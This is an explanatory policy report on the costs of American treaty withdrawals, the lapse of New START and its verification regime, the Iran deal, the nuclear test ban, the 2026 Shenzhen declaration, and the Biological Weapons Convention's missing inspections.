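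These results are limited evidence about nuclear weapons. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties, so the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty isn't in the data. Counting ratifications also gives a minor technical protocol the same weight as a major arms agreement, so an 8% fall in the total could reflect trivial losses or the loss of one important agreement.

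von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, looked at departures from international organisations and found other costs. Countries that left tended to get worse ratings for political risk and to lose some investor confidence. They were less likely to win election to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states signed fewer treaties with them later. Their material losses were limited, partly, the two political scientists think, because states choose to leave bodies they can afford to lose. The United States has a permanent Council seat, so one of these costs doesn't apply to it at all.

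Such comparisons are harder to interpret because countries that leave tend to differ from those that stay. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026), which covers 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, found that leavers' policies had often drifted away from those of other members and that leavers were frequently losing power relative to them. A government like that might sign fewer treaties even if it stayed. Schmidt's check for a decline before the exit partly addresses this problem, but a new leader could withdraw and begin signing fewer treaties at the same time.

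A University of Washington dissertation, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, provides evidence to the contrary. It counts more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, and the states most prone to leave were often among the most committed to cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands. Many of these exits were presumably routine, as when a government drops an old labour convention because it has ratified the newer version. Other governments evidently don't treat every exit as a betrayal. The reasons for leaving matter, and so does whether the departing state offers an alternative to the agreement.

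Threatening to leave can also get a state what it wants. After Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, its other members moved faster on their promise to spend 2% of national income on defence, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, and the United States stayed. They estimate that governments carry out only about 10% of such threats, and warn that others will stop believing a country that makes them too often. Schmidt found that withdrawal pushes a treaty's remaining members to reform it but slows reform of other treaties, because relations with the leaver have soured. A government that wants one treaty changed might accept slower reform of the others.

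### Whether people blame the president or the country

Ratification records cover only what governments did, so they miss agreements that nobody proposed because nobody expected them to last. Researchers have studied this effect with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers.

Renshon and colleagues tested whether a reputation belongs to a country or to its leader. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 Americans, recruited online, to read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. Some read that one country had stood firm in earlier crises, and others that it had backed down. The first group put the chance that it would stand firm in this dispute at 80%, and the second group put it at 35%. When the country had since changed leaders, its past behaviour still moved the estimates by about 35 percentage points. The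 effect was larger when the same leader was still in charge, and the part of the effect due to the leader grew when he had "complete" control over foreign policy. A second experiment, using a detailed scenario about the United States and Iran, gave broadly similar results.

The experiments suggest that a new president inherits much of his predecessor's reputation. But they concern standing firm in a confrontation, and someone could reasonably expect a country to be tough in a crisis and careless about its treaties. The finding on control also weakens the main finding in the American case, because presidents who decide on exits alone give other governments good reason to blame the president rather than the country. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter reporting another survey experiment, suggests that views of a new leader depend on both the state's earlier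 conduct and what the leader then says and does.

Opinion polls seem to track the president more closely. The Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In Canada, 35% called the United States a reliable partner, down from 83% in 2022, and in Japan the share fell from 76% to 59%, according to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026). The share fell by more than 40 points in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The White House replied that Trump had restored American strength and was deterring threats. Press would recognise that argument, since other countries may take a strong country's threats seriously even if they dislike it.

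These figures don't isolate the effect of leaving treaties. Tariffs and Trump's talk of annexing Canada probably caused much of the fall there. In 2022, more than four in five Canadians considered the United States reliable, although the exits of Trump's first term were well known, so the public, at least, forgave a great deal once Biden took office.

Two experiments look at whether foreigners worry about American politics itself, whoever is president. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, surveyed 2,000 British adults in October 2018 and prompted some of them to think about the divide between Republicans and Democrats. Those respondents did not expect the United States to abandon its existing security commitments, but they were less willing to enter future partnerships with it and more doubtful about its global leadership. Reminders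 that the parties want different policies had more effect than reminders that their supporters dislike each other, which suggests that people worried about sudden changes of policy.

The more recent study, Webley-Brown and Sukin's *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (2025), covers the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain. It varied the president's party, how partisan the president was, how polarized the two parties were, and whether one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Which party held power made little difference to people's confidence in American nuclear protection, but partisanship, polarization and divided government all lowered it. *New cross-national survey data*, Peace Research Center Prague's notice of the published article, suggests that doubts about American reliability may remain after the other party takes power. Like Myrick, Webley-Brown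 and Sukin surveyed ordinary citizens, who know less than diplomats about how treaties work and how they end.

American voters don't seem to do much to keep the risk of exit low. Chaudoin's *Promises or policies?*, a survey experiment on trade, found that people who already had a view on free trade reacted little to learning that their leader had broken an agreement. Only those with no opinion on trade cared much. Views on the Open Skies exit split by party. In an experiment that gave four groups different arguments, an average of 74.5% of Democrats opposed the exit and 67.7% of Republicans supported it, according to The Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*.

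Tingley and Tomz found in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* that criticism from foreign countries made Americans slightly more supportive of complying with the Paris Agreement. Such criticism evidently didn't prevent either US withdrawal from the agreement. Arias argues in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that announcing a withdrawal mainly influences the leader's own supporters and leaves public support in other countries largely intact, which she thinks makes it easier for the United States to return.

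### When a president reverses a predecessor

The evidence closest to the American situation comes from a side test in Schmidt's study. It compared exits followed by a change of leader within six years with exits after which the same leader stayed on, and the loss of cooperation was about the same in both groups. This is evidence against the idea that a new president undoes the damage. The test didn't distinguish successors who rejoined the treaty from those who stayed out, so it doesn't show how much a return like Biden's helps.

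France in the 1960s is the best counterexample. In March 1966 Charles de Gaulle pulled out of NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces, which forced the alliance to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. American and West German officials were furious, even though he had been signalling the move for years. NATO members ratified fewer treaties alongside France over the next few years, but the shortfall began to shrink around the time of de Gaulle's death in 1970 and had disappeared by 1972. Many officials had believed the alliance could wait him out. Allies could take the same view of Trump after his first term, but that became much harder when Americans elected him again.

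A government can tolerate a higher risk of American exit if it is confident that the United States will return. The repeated game assumed that exits are permanent, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about half of the states that leave an organisation later rejoin it. If every American exit lasted exactly one term, then with d = 0.6 the other government would keep complying until the risk of exit reached about 42% per term, compared with 17% when exits are permanent.

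Other states have some reason to expect the United States to return to climate and cultural bodies, since it has rejoined the Paris Agreement once and UNESCO twice, although one of the UNESCO absences lasted nearly two decades. They have much less reason to expect this in arms control, where no president has brought back the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties. Russia was a party to all three and has little reason to treat an American exit from an arms treaty as temporary.

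The game also spreads burdens and benefits evenly over time, but real agreements often don't. A country that dismantles missiles or hands over nuclear material in the first year can't recover them if the next US president leaves the agreement in the fifth. Myrick's respondents, who trusted existing commitments more than future ones, may have sensed this risk. If so, other governments will still sign agreements with the United States that bring quick benefits, but they will resist those that require large, irreversible steps at the start, even under a president who opposed every earlier exit.

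## The loss of nuclear limits and inspections

Russia and the United States kept to New START's limits after they had stopped checking each other's compliance. American inspectors last visited a Russian base in March 2020, the two governments stopped exchanging data in 2023, and the legal limits expired on 5 February 2026.

### What New START limited

New START covered strategic weapons, meaning those with the range to reach the other country's homeland. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. A third limit capped launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in use. Liang and Kimball (2026) write in *New START on the Brink* that the third limit was meant to stop either side from keeping many spare launchers that it could quickly fill. They also write that the warhead limit was about 30% below the 2,200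 allowed by the previous treaty, signed in 2002, which had no verification provisions of its own.

The real arsenals are larger than the 1,550 figure. Negotiators counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. They also left out warheads in storage and all shorter-range (tactical) weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. In total, the United States has about 3,700 warheads, Russia 4,400 and China 600, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures from November 2026 quoted in Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*.

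The table gives some of the totals that each side declared, which the State Department published.

| Declaration | US warheads | Russian warheads | US launchers and bombers | Russian launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,124 | 865 |
| March 2012 | 1,737 | 1,492 | 1,040 | 881 |
| September 2016 | 1,367 | 1,796 | 848 | 847 |
| February 2018 (deadline) | 1,350 | 1,444 | 800 | 779 |
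| September 2022 (last exchange) | 1,420 | 1,549 | 800 | 759 |

The launcher ceiling constrained the United States more, which had to give up more than 300 launchers and bombers. Russia never had as many launchers, but it put more warheads on each missile, so the warhead ceiling mattered more for Russia.

### How the two sides checked

Twice a year, each government declared how many warheads it had deployed, with separate figures for each missile and submarine base. In between, it notified the other whenever a weapon moved or changed status. For example, it had to report any bomber that left its home country for more than 24 hours. The two countries exchanged 1,800 notices in the treaty's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and more than 25,000 by early 2023.

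Inspectors then checked the declarations. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites. Both used all 18 in the first year. The 1991 START treaty had allowed 28 a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each New START inspection covered more and that there were fewer Russian sites to inspect.

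At a base with deployed missiles, the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each one. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads. A government considering false figures had to weigh the chance of being caught, which grew with each visit. If it hid extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors picked at random on ten visits a year, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles in the first year and an 88% chance within two years.

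The two sides also swapped flight data from up to five missile tests a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Complaints went to a joint commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

### What each side can no longer see

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that sanctions and flight bans kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notices. The United States withheld its data in March and its notices from 1 June. Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023) reported that the United States also stopped sharing information about its missile tests.

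The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) gives the best account of what the United States lost. Officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But they thought Russia had probably been close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have gone slightly over it. Russia's last declared total was one warhead below that limit, so even a minor change could have put it in breach. The department could not certify that Russia had complied, although it did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American security.

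Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see inside a missile's nose cone, so a Russian missile with six warheads looks much like the same missile with four. Officials can still pick up some signs, such as traffic around warhead stores. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the suspicion about 2024 came from this sort of intelligence, not from inspections. The State Department conceded that even inspections wouldn't have removed all doubt about the exact number.

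Russia has probably lost less information than the United States. Congress debates American nuclear budgets in public, and the United States published its own totals for March 2023 after it stopped sending Russia the detailed data. Russia has no such public record, so American officials relied more on the treaty for information they could not get elsewhere.

Most of the checks had already stopped, so the lapse in 2026 took away less information than one might expect. But it ended the legal duty to restart them, as well as each side's promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. That promise had held throughout the suspension, at least on paper. The lapse also ended the joint commission, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that without it both sides will tend to plan for the worst case.

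A few older arrangements survive. The United States and Russia still warn each other before long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement, and each staffs a risk reduction centre day and night. On 11 September 2001, American officials used the US centre to reassure the Kremlin that US forces were not on alert against Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

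Russian officers seem unlikely to inspect American missile bases again soon. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which governments would use national or commercial satellites to check agreed numbers of launchers and bombers. This could work for the ceilings of 700 and 800 on launchers and bombers, but it would do much less for the ceiling of 1,550 on warheads, which aren't visible to satellites.

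### How the earlier treaties ended

The loss of nuclear limits began in 2001, when the United States gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty. Russia's parliament had approved START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, in 2000 on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

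The Bush administration could fairly argue that the exit didn't stop reductions. Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but not a threat to Russia, and three weeks before the exit took effect, he and Bush signed the treaty that set the 2,200-warhead ceiling. START II was in trouble before 2001, as Russia's parliament had delayed ratifying it for seven years. Even so, Russia kept its multiple-warhead missiles, which are now its main way of adding warheads quickly. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile, as his answer to the ABM exit. American officials now want a new treaty to cover these weapons.

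The United States has a stronger case for leaving the INF Treaty than for its other withdrawals. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991. Washington first accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later of deploying it. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold, and displayed one to foreign officers in January 2019. The Americans did not attend, arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at it.

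The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspector had the right to check the American claim that Russia had broken it. The American evidence remains secret, but NATO governments with quite different politics accepted it, which is considerable support for the claim. Russia complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon tested a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family, but insisted that the Romanian launchers were set up differently. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy missiles the treaty had banned. NATO dismissed the promise as worthless, and Russia dropped it in August 2025.

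The United States lost little information by leaving the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, because its satellites take better pictures than the treaty's aircraft did. Allies without such satellites lost more after Russia also withdrew.

Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 was the first step in this series that Moscow clearly took before Washington. Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and future talks included British and French weapons. He also argued that it made no sense to let Americans inspect Russian bomber bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. The treaty has no clause allowing a party to suspend it for such reasons, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid.

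### The Russian offer and the demand to include China

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to resume inspections. Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea. In an interview published in January 2026, however, he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", and said he would get a better one.

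Accounts differ on whether Trump refused the offer. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, writes that he did. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered, and that negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

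The administration's reasons were partly about Russia. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and complained that New START did not address it. Two Republican chairmen on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) wrote to Marco Rubio that the treaty had constrained the United States while Russia exploited it. Members of Congress who favoured keeping the limits cited the "continued value" of arms control with Moscow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*.

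The larger reason was China. An American president who must deter both Russia and China may want more than 1,550 warheads, and a treaty with Russia alone would forbid that however fast China builds its arsenal. Trump told the New York Times that he would still make a deal with Russia without the Chinese, but his officials called for multilateral talks. American negotiators had taken the same approach in 2020, when they set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs in Vienna. In February, China's disarmament ambassador answered DiNanno that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that Washington should accept Putin's offer.

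A warhead limit that would suit the United States, Russia and China is hard to find. If each could have 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its total arsenal and still comply, which would not address the American complaint. If all three froze their arsenals at current levels, China would have to accept having about a sixth as many warheads as the United States. Trump said in November that the Chinese ask him to cut 2,000 warheads first. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times China's total, but no president is likely to do it. As a far more ambitious step for later, the European Council on Foreign Relations raises a voluntary commitment by all three to New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who notes that China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded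 every launcher it has. Beijing might accept such a limit because it would not have to give anything up, but that also makes the limit less valuable to Washington.

The United States would have lost little by accepting Putin's offer. It would have been trusting Russia without inspections, but it had already done so for three years, and its officials were confident that Russia hadn't cheated on a large scale. Adding warheads to submarines takes many months, so a one-year pause would have delayed American plans only slightly. The best argument for refusing is that Moscow would have kept the limits it liked without having to negotiate over its tactical weapons or inspections. By December, though, the refusal had not led to negotiations on any of these subjects.

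### Iran before and after the American exit

The Iran nuclear deal allows a closer before-and-after comparison, because IAEA inspectors measured Iran's uranium throughout. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use fuel enriched to 3–5%, and bombs need about 90%. Most of the enrichment work is done at the lower levels, so a stock at 60% is already close to weapons grade.

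| | Under the deal, 2016 to early 2019 | After the American exit, by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
| Stock | At most 300 kg of low-enriched material | Included 440.9 kg of uranium at 60% |
| Estimated time to make material for one bomb | About a year | Perhaps a week or two |
| Inspector access | Daily at enrichment sites, plus centrifuge workshops and the right to ask for other sites | Declared nuclear sites only; no view of centrifuge workshops |

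Iran kept to the nuclear deal's limits for a year after Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. It exceeded the uranium limits in July 2019, then began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. It ended the deal's extra inspections in February 2021 and removed cameras that the IAEA had installed under the deal in June 2022. By the agency's measure of about 42 kg per bomb, Iran's stock of 60% uranium in June 2025 was enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

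Supporters of the exit make two serious arguments. The first is that the main limits would have expired by 2031, after which Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it liked. This argument is weaker than it was in 2018, since the limits would still be in force today. The second is that Iran took its biggest step, enriching to 60%, while Biden was in office and offering to return to the deal, so it was not simply responding to Trump's pressure. But the talks of 2021 and 2022 failed partly because Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden's negotiators said they couldn't give. By then Iran had learned that an American promise might last only one term, and it had more to bargain with than in 2015.

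In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country within days. Some returned later in the summer, but not to the bombed sites. When a wider war began at the end of February 2026, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% for more than eight months. Air strikes can destroy centrifuges, but they don't reveal where the uranium is. Defenders of the strikes argue that the year of warning had already been lost before the strikes, and that inspectors had been reporting on a programme they couldn't stop.

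### The test ban and the NPT

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have not. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which Putin said was to match the American position. Both countries remain signatories, and Russia promised not to test unless the United States did. The treaty's network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories operates even though the treaty isn't in force, and detected all six North Korean tests.

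On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi* noted that he might have meant missile tests rather than nuclear explosions, and that the last American nuclear explosion was in 1992. Days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. The administration has since accused China of testing in secret, and the two governments have discussed the accusation quietly this year.

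If Russia or China is carrying out very small nuclear explosions, which monitors can miss, the United States is following a stricter rule than its rivals. But the United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so an open return to testing would teach Chinese weapons designers much more than American ones.

States without nuclear weapons judge these losses by the disarmament promise in Article VI of the NPT. New START lapsed a few months before the parties' review conference in New York in spring 2026, leaving no treaty limits on American or Russian strategic forces. Review conferences adopt a final document only by consensus. They failed to do so in 2015 and again in 2022, when Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Even an agreed document does not guarantee much. In 2000 all parties, including the United States, endorsed 13 steps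 that included bringing START II into force and preserving the ABM Treaty, but both treaties were abandoned within about two years.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for 80 minutes, the first meeting between the leaders of the three countries. Their joint text, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has a preamble and four numbered points. The preamble commits them to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". The first three points concern UN reform, the supply of refined fuels, and their shared view that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.

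The fourth point deals with nuclear weapons in two sentences. The presidents repeated the old formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised talks among the three countries on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration commits Trump, Xi and Putin only to talks, and even that commitment is political rather than legally binding. The presidents set no date, named no negotiators and agreed no ceiling on any weapon. They didn't restore New START's limits, arrange any inspections or mention nuclear testing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin afterwards acknowledged that the goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reported that Xi had urged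 regular high-level exchanges and mechanisms for managing crises, but the declaration includes neither.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used the wording about nuclear war in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Kimball points out that the 2022 statement went further, since the five also declared a desire to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010, with no tangible result on arms control.

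Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* argues that Shenzhen was progress because the United States, Russia and China had no joint channel at all in February. Xi also left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission seems more likely to be a host's politeness than a quiet signal of a change in position, because Trump told Fox News that same morning that China had requested a cut of 2,000 warheads.

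Portal Obronny expects a dialogue without verification to give China standing and time to keep building its arsenal. That is plausible, but the talks could still produce modest results. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China agree to warn each other before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China has voluntarily given notice of two recent tests over the Pacific. China could also set up its own round-the-clock centre, as Washington and Moscow did. Neither step would require China to reveal or limit its arsenal. The first sign that the dialogue is real will be the governments appointing people to conduct it, perhaps around the G20 summit in Florida in December.

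### Whether an arms race follows

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that if the United States and Russia loaded every weapon they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though it considers this highly unlikely.

| Force | Warheads it could add | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | About 400, by putting three warheads on half the missiles | Money, staff and time that a late modernisation programme already needs |
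| US submarines | 800 to 900 in theory, 400 to 500 realistically | Each submarine must return to port, so many months |
| US bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks, but live weapons on bombers raise the risk of accidents and terrorism |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | Constraints similar to the American ones |
| Russian submarines | 200 to 300 | Fuller missiles give planners fewer options |
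| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Fairly quick |

New START's expiry did not change how many weapons each side could load on its bombers, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it carried. Excluding bombers, the expiry allows the United States to add roughly 800 to 900 warheads and Russia 600 to 700. Those would be increases of about 60% for the United States and a little over 40% for Russia over the totals they declared in September 2022.

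Those who doubt that an arms race will follow point to tight budgets and limited production capacity. The estimated cost of the new American land-based missile, Sentinel, rose by 81% to about $141 billion. Congress wanted the country to make 80 plutonium warhead cores a year by 2030, but the weapons agency has admitted it will miss that date. Russia is paying for a war, and its new heavy missile, Sarmat, appears to have exploded in its silo during a test in 2024.

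These are good reasons to doubt that either side will soon build a much larger force. They matter less for the first few hundred extra warheads, which are already in storage. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, told senators in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading extra warheads if the United States began to expand its force. Which side got ahead would depend more on presidential decisions and dockyard schedules than on factories.

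History gives some support to both sides, since informal limits held for several years but governments expanded what those limits left out. No treaty cap on strategic missiles was legally in force between 1977, when the first SALT agreement expired, and 1994, although the Federation of American Scientists describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 without one. For roughly the first half of that period, the US and Soviet governments informally stayed within limits on launchers. They also put many more warheads on each launcher, which those limits did little to prevent, and the Soviet strategic arsenal roughly doubled.

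China's nuclear arsenal more than doubled in five years while New START was in force, and China was never a party, so the treaty's expiry cannot explain that growth. Expiry may still affect both countries' future decisions, because a larger American force would give Beijing another reason to build, and the Chinese build-up is already Washington's main reason for wanting a larger force.

A small American step, reopening launch tubes on submarines, may be the first test of Russia's promise. The United States had disabled four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines to comply with New START. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to begin reopening them after 1 March 2026. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in September 2022, so any reopened tube would put it over the treaty's ceiling unless it retires another launcher or bomber. Lavrov says Russia will respect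 that ceiling only while the United States does. Russian officials would have to rely on American budget documents and guesswork, because satellites would struggle to see the change inside a submarine and Russia can no longer send inspectors.

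## Biological weapons and disease control with less American support

Unlike the nuclear treaties, which lost inspections that had once worked, the Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspections. It came closest with the draft protocol that the United States rejected in 2001. The American exit from WHO also weakens the convention, because WHO's outbreak reports are one of the few ways to notice a biological attack or an accident at a secret laboratory.

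### What the convention forbids and why it has no inspectors

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. The article doesn't list specific germs, so it also covers any that scientists have created since 1972. Because the ban depends on purpose, a vial of anthrax that is legal in a vaccine laboratory would be illegal in a weapons laboratory. An inspector would therefore have to judge what the people in a biological laboratory meant to do, whereas New START inspectors could count warheads.

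A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an inquiry. Russia made the first complaint to the Council in October 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, which only China joined it in voting for.

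The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspectors goes back to its negotiation. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from a cheap weapon that others could copy. The Soviet Union generally refused on-site inspections in arms treaties. American officials doubted that inspections would work in biology and thought a country that cheated would gain little military advantage. In 1971 the two governments submitted identical drafts without inspections.

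### The hidden Soviet programme

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that did civilian medical research and secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat and the army's own sites employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The next year the United States accused Moscow of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. Moscow blamed infected meat, and because no outsider had a right to visit the city, some respected Western scientists found this plausible for years. The truth came out mainly through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, fled to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted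 that the programme existed.

Inspections would have made the Soviet programme harder to hide, but they might not have exposed it. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw test chambers and production capacity that their hosts could not convincingly explain. They left sure that the work was offensive, but they had no proof. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had powers that no government would accept in an ordinary treaty, and they still needed four years to get an admission. Iraq made it in July 1995, after the inspectors traced imports of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, far beyond what Iraqi hospitals could use.

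### The draft protocol and the American rejection

From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol to add inspections. Under the last draft, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some other sites, such as large production plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to declared sites chosen at random, and asked for further visits where a declaration was unclear. Any party could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak, but a site investigation would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's executive council.

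On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. His technical objection was that it would neither verify compliance nor deter a determined cheat. A weapons programme can use ordinary fermenters, grow a large stock from a tiny sample and clean up within days, so inspectors visiting declared sites would mostly have checked people who were following the rules.

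He also said the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so foreign inspectors would have visited many American companies, whose most valuable property may be a strain of bacteria or a production method. Russian officials had already toured Pfizer plants under a 1992 agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States that followed Yeltsin's admission, while the Russian army kept its main sites closed.

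Supporters of the protocol replied that inspectors had worked in chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 without wrecking the industry. Under that convention, hosts can cover equipment and negotiate what inspectors see. Supporters also said that American negotiators had themselves narrowed the declarations and visits that the US government then called too weak. The two sides agreed more than they admitted on the main technical point, since few supporters claimed that visits would reliably catch a cheat. Supporters argued instead that having to file false declarations and risk a visit would make cheating harder, and that a legal right of access would have been useful after an event like Sverdlovsk.

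In September, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and assembled a small production plant from commercial parts. The report changed how people saw the worry about biodefence secrets. The government called both projects defensive, but critics replied that it would have called the same work in Iran a violation.

The American objections to the 2001 draft were serious, but they don't explain why Washington also tried to end the talks. In December 2001 it proposed terminating the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. The Bush administration instead offered national criminal laws and stronger UN procedures for investigating suspicious outbreaks. In 2004 the Security Council adopted part of this agenda by requiring every state to keep biological weapons from terrorists. But this did nothing to check governments,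 which had run all the large programmes. China, India, Iran and Pakistan also disliked parts of the draft, so it might have failed even if the United States had accepted it.

### The convention's staff and declarations

The BWC's support unit in Geneva has had four permanent posts since the 2022 review conference added one. The parties spend roughly $2 million a year on the convention, mostly on meetings. The chemical weapons inspectorate has about 500 staff and spends more than €70 million a year.

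The yearly declarations are the closest thing the convention has to routine checking. Governments report on high-security laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. The parties called the declarations "politically binding" when they created them in 1986, and still disagree about whether that makes filing compulsory. Fewer than half of the parties filed one in any year before 2021, according to the academic article *BWC confidence-building measures*. Roughly a hundred do now. Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told the parties in August 2025 that the numbers were rising, especially among governments filing for the first time (CBW Events, 2025). But the convention has no formal capacity to compile or summarise the declarations, so a government that files a false one is unlikely to face consequences unless another government reads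 it closely.

### The working group before its last session

The 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda after 21 years by creating a working group on strengthening the convention. The Biden administration welcomed it as "a step forward", in a statement reprinted in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The group covers seven topics and works by consensus. It was supposed to finish in December 2025 but ran out of time, and its tenth and last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*.

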